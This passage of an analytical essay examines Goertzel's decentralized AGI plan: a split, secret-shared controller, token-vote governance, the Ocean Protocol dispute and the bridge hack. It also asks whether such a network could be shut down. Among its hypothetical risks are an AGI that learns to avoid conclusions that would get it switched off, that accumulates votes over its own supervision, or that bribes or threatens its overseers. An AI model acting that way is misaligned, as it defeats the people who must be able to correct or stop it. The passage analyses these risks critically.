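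Goertzel argues that this protection need not make the system much less capable, because there are many almost equally good ways to reason and his team can pick one that is hard to copy. This assumes that such a method exists and is fast enough. If each protected choice took a tenth of a second to pass between distant machines, a chain of a million choices would take about 28 hours. A fork with a cruder controller on one machine could try many more steps in that time. Goertzel would therefore protect only the most valuable choices, but a fork could copy the rest.

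### How an attacker might get round it

An attacker could imitate the controller from its outputs without attacking the shares. Developers already train models on the answers of better ones, a practice called distillation, and The Decoder suggests in a headline that this may explain Kimi K3's weakness at the hardest hacking tasks. If so, imitation copies much of a model's ability but loses the most advanced skills. Goertzel considers distillation the main remaining attack. He would limit how much anyone can query the controller, watch for suspicious patterns and make the controller depend on changing conditions. But the most valuable part of the controller is a set of general methods that work in many fields, and these probably don't change very quickly. An imitator who learned them could look up current information himself.

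Fake identities would defeat the scheme more directly. The 0.3 percent chance of finding five dangerous parties among 100 assumes that each party is a different person. Someone who ran five reputable-looking nodes could form the whole group alone. Goertzel acknowledges that the scheme depends on a reliable system of identity and reputation, which has been the hardest part of decentralized markets for AI agents to build.

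Five real parties might also agree to do something terrible. Secret sharing prevents theft of the controller, but it does not stop an authorized coalition from asking a harmful question. Such coalitions can form very easily, as when about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. An attacker could also divide a dangerous project into many innocent-looking questions, each needing few approvals, and combine the answers on his own computer. Goertzel would screen tasks and refuse some, so the network would need the same kind of safeguards that closed companies use now.

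Leaks are a more ordinary danger. A programmer might record the controller's calculations in a log while looking for a fault, and if the controller could be reconstructed from even one log, the scheme would fail. A thief could also break into nodes one at a time until he had enough shares. The usual defence is to replace the shares regularly without changing the secret. In the toy example, the nodes could add the line 4*x*, which is 0 at *x* = 0 and so leaves the secret unchanged, and the shares would become 1, 8 and 4. A thief who combined node 1's old share with node 2's new one would get 8 instead of 5. This protects the network only if the nodes replace their shares before a thief can collect enough of them.

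Goertzel admits that the network would not be properly hard to copy until it had accumulated enough protected experience. Before then, anyone could save a copy and keep improving it. The code that teaches Hyperon to control its reasoning would be public throughout, so a government with large data centers could use it to train its own controller. Goertzel concedes that a state might rebuild enough of the network's advantage to be dangerous.

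A split controller would still protect much better than published weights against a small group with little money, and the cryptography behind it is well established. But Goertzel has only begun to work out the mathematics for Hyperon, and he has not shown that a copy without the controller would be weak. If public code and a good open language model are enough to cause a catastrophe, guarding the rest of the system will not prevent one.

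### Whether it is still open source

In 2012 Goertzel and Pitt described open AGI as something people would develop like Linux. Anybody could read, run and change it. A network with a split controller would keep the public code and the open development process. But nobody could download its most valuable part, the learned knowledge, so it would be more like a closed model with an unusual form of ownership.

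This scheme would weaken public scrutiny. Goertzel's best argument for Hyperon is that people can read its reasoning, but here they could read only the steps it took, not the controller that chose them. If the controller had learned to avoid conclusions that would make people switch it off, inspectors would have to infer this from its choices, much as they do with a neural network. His plan includes cryptographic proofs about selected facts, which could show that the nodes had followed the rules and run the controller correctly, but not that the controller was good.

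The right to fork also protects users from bad leadership. The OpenOffice volunteers could leave because they could take a working program with them. People who objected to how a few large token holders ran Goertzel's network could take only the public code. The better the network prevents malicious forks, the better it prevents honest ones, because the same mathematics blocks both.

### An engineered pathogen

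Goertzel calls synthetic biology an example of where his case is weakest. In his scenario, an AGI a tenth as intelligent as the global network is enough for a group to design a disease that kills most of humanity. The group hides in a bunker for a month, then comes out to take over the world. On the scale used above, θ here is a tenth of the network's ability.

Such a group would need to be ahead in only one skill, and only for a short time. Suppose a fork leads the network in hacking for one month. Defenders could catch up in the second month and repair most of the damage. But if the fork led in designing pathogens, the group could release one during the first month, and the network could not undo the release even after overtaking the fork. In Bostrom's terms, this would be a black ball that a few people could use.

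Defenders are also limited by how fast factories and hospitals can work. In 2020, almost 11 months passed between the publication of the coronavirus's genome and the first authorization of a fully tested vaccine. CEPI, an international vaccine coalition, wants to cut this to 100 days. If cases of an unchecked disease doubled every five days, one case would become more than a million in that time. A highly capable network might design the vaccine in an hour, but people would still have to test it, make billions of doses and deliver them.

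The danger so far is uncertain. CAISI's biology test measured how often GLM-5.2 answered and in how much detail, but not whether its answers were right. Even with correct instructions, a group would still have to do difficult laboratory work. Few terrorists have had the skill to do it, although an AGI might coach them through it.

Goertzel replies that secrecy would not reliably prevent misuse either, because spies steal secrets and engineers rediscover them. But partial protection is still valuable. If keeping an AGI closed reduced the number of parties who could misuse it from 100 to 10, and each had a 1 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would misuse it would fall from 63 percent to about 10 percent. Even a few years' delay would give people time to prepare.

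The most useful preparations would be physical. Companies that make DNA to order could check every customer and sequence, governments could store protective masks, and builders could install better air filters. These measures would help no matter which AI designed the pathogen. Goertzel's network could recommend all of them and work out the details, but it would have no authority to make a DNA company refuse a customer.

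## Who governs a network run by token holders

In Goertzel's network, somebody would have to decide which tasks to refuse, which updates to accept and which nodes to trust. He calls this responsibility "stewardship", and it is the last of his seven conditions.

Goertzel distrusts companies and states in this role because they put profit or national power first. He argues that a network's aims are, by construction, "some blend of its participants". *Distributed, decentralized, and democratized artificial intelligence* (2018), which uses SingularityNET as its case study, similarly criticizes an oligopoly of huge corporations that serve their own stakeholders.

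A company combines the aims of its owners in proportion to their shares, and a network that counts votes by tokens does much the same. Many token holders want the price to rise, just as shareholders do, and most of the world's 8 billion people own no tokens. Such a network would serve humanity better than a company only if its tokens were spread very widely, or if something besides tokens counted in its votes.

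Goertzel himself gives a reason to expect token ownership to become concentrated. In *The crusade against the oligopolies*, he borrows an argument from the writer Per Molander about people who bet against each other repeatedly. If a bet costs $100 and has an even chance of paying $300, someone with only $100 has a 50 percent chance of losing everything on the first try, while someone with $10,000 can keep betting and gain $50 a time on average. Small advantages therefore grow until one player owns nearly everything. Goertzel uses this argument to explain the dominance of Big Tech, and he adds that fairly few parties control the cryptocurrencies that make up most of the market. He wants to change the rules by creating new kinds of money, but anyone can accumulate those too if they are for sale. He also warns that decentralization is "not intrinsically a good thing".

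### One token, one vote

Fetch.ai, SingularityNET's main partner, has a typical voting system. According to Blockworks, any holder can propose a change by putting down a deposit. Holders who have staked their tokens (locked them up to help secure the network) then have five days to vote. A proposal passes if more than half of the votes are in favour and less than a third are vetoes, not counting abstentions.

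Suppose three large holders own a quarter of the tokens and always vote, while only a fifth of the small holders' tokens take part.

| Holder | Share of tokens | Share of votes cast |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 14% | 35% |
| Bao | 7% | 17.5% |
| Carla | 4% | 10% |
| 10,000 small holders | 75% | 37.5% |

Under simple majority rule, Ada and Bao decide everything with 21 percent of the tokens. Under Fetch.ai's rule, Ada alone can also block any proposal. The small holders could veto a plan from Ada and Bao without Carla's help, but only if almost nine-tenths of their votes were vetoes.

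Real blockchain organizations are often at least this unequal. Many call themselves DAOs, or decentralized autonomous organizations, which make decisions by token vote and keep their money in smart contracts. In 2022 the analysis company Chainalysis found that in several of the ten large DAOs it studied, less than 1 percent of holders had 90 percent of the voting power. "The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs", a 2023 study of 21 DAOs by Rainer Feichtinger and colleagues, found that in most of them fewer than ten participants controlled a majority. These figures are based on blockchain addresses, which don't correspond exactly to people, since one person may own fifty addresses and an exchange may hold tokens for thousands of customers at a single address.

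Turnout is often low as well. In an extreme case from 2026, two wallets voted on a plan to close the lending project Abracadabra, White reports in *Abracadabra proposes winding down after string of hacks*. The backing for the project's $1 token had fallen to about four cents. An earlier vote with similarly low turnout had handed "stewardship" to a new group that promised to revive the project. Wallets under the project's control later moved about $8.3 million without explanation.

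Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, argued in his 2021 essay "Moving beyond coin voting governance" that higher turnout would not solve the deeper problem, which is that a token combines a vote with a financial stake in the network and the market can separate the two. In April 2022 an attacker borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency, used it to gain a majority in a project called Beanstalk, voted to send himself the project's money, and repaid the loan, all in a single transaction. He therefore had no stake in what happened to Beanstalk afterwards.

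Votes can also be very cheap to buy. Suppose 10,000 people own equal numbers of tokens, and a proposal would destroy $1 million of the network's value, or $100 each. An attacker offers $10 a vote. A selfish holder should accept unless their vote has at least a one in ten chance of deciding the outcome, and the real chance is far lower. The attacker can therefore buy a majority for about $50,000, while control of a superintelligence would be worth vastly more.

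Some voters might be AIs. Agents on SingularityNET's marketplace earn tokens for their services. If those tokens carry votes, a very successful AGI could have more votes than anyone else on how it is supervised.

### Reputation, identity and constitutions

Goertzel accepts that large token holders, or "whales", can take control of a network that weights votes by stake. He proposes that ASI:Chain give weight to reputation, spread participation widely and set constitutional limits on what the group may do.

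Nobody can simply buy reputation on an exchange, so a large token holder who arrived yesterday would have less say than a programmer who had done good work for five years. But people can sell their accounts or praise one another's work to raise their scores. Even if nobody cheated, the system would favour the founders and their staff, who have been there longest, and somebody would have to write the formula for the scores.

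Another remedy is to give each person one vote, which requires proof that voters are distinct people. Even milder rules that favour small holders need this proof. If a holder's votes equal the square root of their tokens, 10,000 tokens give 100 votes, but a holder who splits those tokens equally among 100 false accounts gets 10 votes from each, or 1,000 in total.

World, a project that Sam Altman co-founded, tries to solve this by scanning people's irises. A scan can show that a unique person opened an account, but not who uses it later. In 2023 traders were selling verified accounts for about $30. At that price, a million votes would cost $30 million, less than SingularityNET raised from its own token sale. The organization that runs the scanners would also gain the power to decide who counts as a person. Even a fair vote may produce a bad decision, because few people could judge a change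 to an AGI's reasoning software.

Constitutional limits make capturing the network less rewarding. The network's software could reject any proposal to remove the AGI's limits on self-improvement, even one with 99 percent support. Buterin also favours restricting what token votes can decide. But if a majority can amend the constitution, whoever captures the majority can remove the limits. If nobody can amend it, its mistakes are permanent, much like a mistake in the AI Nanny's goals. The limits also bind only people who keep running the same software, as Ethereum's reversal of the DAO theft showed.

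These remedies would work better together than separately, since a buyer would have to acquire identities and reputations as well as tokens. But Goertzel calls governance capture "a live, unsolved engineering problem" and says that he and his colleagues can't claim to have fully proven solutions. ASI:Chain is still a test network for developers, according to Forkast, so its planned government hasn't yet been tested in an election that anyone would pay to win. The ASI Alliance provides the best available evidence of how Goertzel's allies share power.

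### The merger of 2024

SingularityNET, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, which runs a data marketplace, formed the alliance in March 2024 to build decentralized superintelligence and challenge Big Tech. They agreed to merge their tokens, called AGIX, FET and OCEAN respectively. *$ASI Token Merger Approved!* (2024), Fetch.ai's announcement, set the rates at 0.433350 new tokens for each AGIX, 0.433226 for each OCEAN and one for each FET. Fetch.ai expected the merged token to have a total value of $7.5 billion. In practice the partners issued no new token, and FET took on the new name.

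The three projects approved the merger in different ways, as the law firm Mayer Brown's *Three-Body Problem* (2024) explains. Fetch.ai's holders had to vote three times, SingularityNET's had to approve by a supermajority, and Ocean joined without a token vote. According to CoinGape, Fetch.ai said its first proposal passed with 99.8 percent in favour and had the largest participation in the network's history. The result suggests strong support, but it doesn't show how many people it represents, because votes are counted in tokens.

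The plan put four founders on the alliance's governing council. Humayun Sheikh of Fetch.ai would be chairman, Goertzel would be chief executive, and Trent McConaghy and Bruce Pon of Ocean would be the other members. The alliance would need two-thirds of the council and a majority of token holders to admit a new project, create more tokens or change the constitution. Two-thirds of the council meant three votes, so Ocean's two founders together could block any of these changes. Each of the three foundations would then have to ratify the decision.

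A company's directors have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in its interest. Mayer Brown points out that neither the council nor the foundations had such a duty to token holders. In this respect, the holders were worse off than shareholders of the corporations the alliance opposed. The law firm adds that a few people with the keys to a shared wallet often ultimately control a DAO, and may have no duty to follow its votes.

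### Ocean leaves

In May 2023 Ocean created about 719 million OCEAN, 51 percent of the supply, in a wallet that required signatures from several keyholders. Superintelligence Alliance's *To the ASI & Ocean Communities* quotes Ocean's description of these tokens as "for community incentives". Ocean Protocol Foundation's *The Ocean Token* states that Ocean then gave up control of the contract that issues the token. After that nobody could change the token's rules, but the keyholders could still spend the tokens in the wallet.

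According to Ocean, whose account the alliance relays, the group behind the wallet moved its assets in June 2025 to Ocean Expeditions, a new Cayman Islands entity. Pon was its sole director and one of several keyholders. On 1 July, Ocean Expeditions converted 661 million OCEAN into FET. Unchained reports that the company Bubblemaps analyzed blockchain records and found that the conversion yielded about 286 million FET. Nearly 270 million of these, worth about $120 million, had gone to the exchange Binance or to a private dealer by 14 October. Ocean said that Ocean Expeditions had raised about $22.4 million. Tokens sent to an exchange haven't necessarily been sold, which may explain part of the difference.

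Ocean resigned from the alliance on 9 October 2025. The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET* gives Ocean's reasons as independent funding and the freedom to manage its own token. Forkast cites Ocean as saying that Fetch.ai had been pressuring it to convert. The alliance first responded in public that "transitions are natural". But the board of Superintelligence Alliance, the company behind the alliance, then said that Ocean appeared to have broken its contracts. Without announcing a vote, the board suspended the bridge through which people exchanged OCEAN for FET. This left the owners of about 270 million OCEAN, spread over 37,334 addresses, unable to convert them. The board did take legal advice on whether the community could decide what to do with another 110 million FET set aside for conversions.

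Sheikh then offered a $250,000 reward to anyone who identified who held the keys to the wallet. More than a year after merging his project's token with Ocean's, he apparently didn't know who controlled half of Ocean's original supply. Bubblemaps (2025) collected the public posts from the dispute, including a news report of 24 October that Ocean would return about $120 million in FET to settle it. Eleven days later, a Fetch.ai company and three token holders sued in New York.

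CryptoSlate's *Crypto’s flagship AI project fractures* summarizes the complaint, in which the plaintiffs allege that Ocean misled people about the wallet's independence and that about 263 million FET from it reached the market, more than a tenth of the FET then in circulation. Ocean's lawyer called it "a very strange lawsuit" designed for social media. According to BeInCrypto, Ocean maintains that Ocean Expeditions is independent and owes the alliance nothing, and that Fetch.ai still has to put 110.9 million FET into the bridge. Goertzel said that Ocean's actions had very unpleasantly surprised him, but he left the legal side to the lawyers.

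No court has decided who is right, but neither account helps the case for token voting. If the plaintiffs are right, a few insiders controlled tokens they had promised to the community, and if Ocean is right, an entity with one director controlled them and had no obligation to the alliance. The alliance asked Ocean to identify any community vote approving the conversion or the sales. If the tokens, 11 percent of all FET, had been staked and voted together, their holders could also have vetoed any proposal whenever less than a third of the supply took part.

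The blockchain let outsiders follow the tokens from the wallet to the exchange, which they could rarely do with a private company's money. This supports Goertzel's belief in observability, although the record showed only addresses, so Sheikh couldn't learn from it whose keys had signed.

### Control without votes

The alliance has continued with Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and CUDOS, a computing network that joined in September 2024. The lawsuit was still pending when Blockworks reported on it. Law360's *Fetch Compute, Inc. et al v. Pon et al* (2025) notes that in February 2026 the founders argued that a New York court had no jurisdiction over defendants in Romania and Germany, or over the decentralized organization. If a court accepts such arguments, people harmed by a network may struggle to find anyone to sue.

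In September 2026 an attacker took control of part of the alliance's system without any votes. According to Rekt (2026), a publication that investigates cryptocurrency thefts, the attacker got into SingularityNET's cloud infrastructure and obtained valid signatures for the bridge that moves tokens between blockchains. Toon (2026), in *$2M stolen in triple attack on Fetch.ai, NuNet, and SingularityNET*, reports that the thief drained 8.7 million FET and created 900 million new AGIX, along with more than a billion tokens of other projects. The security company PeckShield counted only 260 million AGIX in an early alert. Thin markets limited the attacker's profit to about $2.25 million, and half a billion tokens of one project, Cogito, sold for $30.

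The sum is small, but the method matters for an AGI governed by token holders. The blockchain's nodes could check whether the signatures were valid, but not who had made them. If tokens carry votes, someone who can forge tokens can forge enough of them to hold a majority. Toon adds that most of the signing keys had reportedly not been changed when the report came out, so the danger may have continued after the theft.

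Several other groups have power that token holders did not vote to give them:

- *Founders and staff.* Blockworks lists six board members of Fetch.ai's foundation, four of whom also hold senior posts at the company. It found no disclosed right for token holders to direct decisions that these organizations make outside the blockchain.
- *Core developers.* They write the updates, and most node owners can't evaluate the code themselves. Holders may have a vote on an update but usually can't write a better one.
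- *Exchanges.* They hold customers' tokens and may be able to vote with them. In 2020 three exchanges used customers' deposits to help the entrepreneur Justin Sun take over Steem, a blockchain for social media. Many users left and started a fork called Hive.
- *Cloud companies.* In November 2022 the German company Hetzner shut down servers that held roughly a fifth of the stake in the blockchain Solana.
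- *Chip suppliers.* Nvidia designs most of the chips for advanced AI and TSMC manufactures them, so governments can restrict a network's growth through two companies. Goertzel hopes that Hyperon will run well on ordinary hardware, but ordinary processors also come from few factories.

A network with a million voters could still depend on all of these, but they restrain one another. Steem's users could also leave because they could copy the whole system. Goertzel's split controller would prevent such copying.

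### Who could switch it off

Some of these points of control would be useful if the AGI became dangerous. A government can order a cloud company to turn off its servers, and today that would stop most advanced AI. Such an order would be much less effective against a network spread over many countries and thousands of private machines. Solana kept running after Hetzner cut off its Solana customers, as a decentralized network should, but the same resilience would be a serious problem in a network that people needed to stop.

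Stopping a network can take fewer token holders than controlling it. On many blockchains, including those that use the same family of software as Fetch.ai's, nodes with more than two-thirds of the stake must approve each new batch of transactions. A group with 40 percent of the stake can't approve anything alone, but it can halt the chain by going offline.

The split controller that Goertzel has proposed for Hyperon has a similar property. Suppose it has 100 nodes, and any 50 can run it together. A thief needs 50 nodes to take it over, while stopping it means shutting down 51. If running it takes 80 nodes, the thief needs 80, but shutting down 21 is enough to stop it. Making the controller harder to seize therefore makes it easier to stop, as long as nobody has reconstructed it elsewhere, so a system that nobody can seize can still have an off switch.

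The switch would not shut down all of Hyperon, because most of it would run on ordinary servers outside the blockchain. Stopping the chain or controller would leave those servers running. Their owners would have to turn them off, perhaps while the AGI was still paying them. If 99 percent of 10,000 owners complied, 100 machines would still be running. Goertzel expects such a fragment to be much weaker than the whole network, but it might still be dangerous.

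People would also have to act in time. In another case that Rekt covered in September 2026, an attacker borrowed $120.4 million on the Cronos blockchain against collateral whose price he had inflated. Cronos recovered $111.2 million by reversing 10,961 batches of transactions, but $9.19 million had already left the chain. A network that could reverse an AGI's transactions could undo its payments and votes, but couldn't recall an email the AGI had sent or delete a copy it had made on someone else's computer.

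The network could give a small emergency council the power to stop everything. This would be faster than waiting for thousands of owners to act, but it would also give an attacker, or the AGI itself, an obvious group of people to bribe or threaten. Blockworks found no public source that identifies who can dissolve Fetch.ai's DAO, or how. Giving the power to any 21 nodes out of 100 would avoid a permanent council, but any 21 owners could then threaten to shut the network down unless they were paid. If hospitals and power stations had come to rely on its AGI, the other 79 would probably pay.
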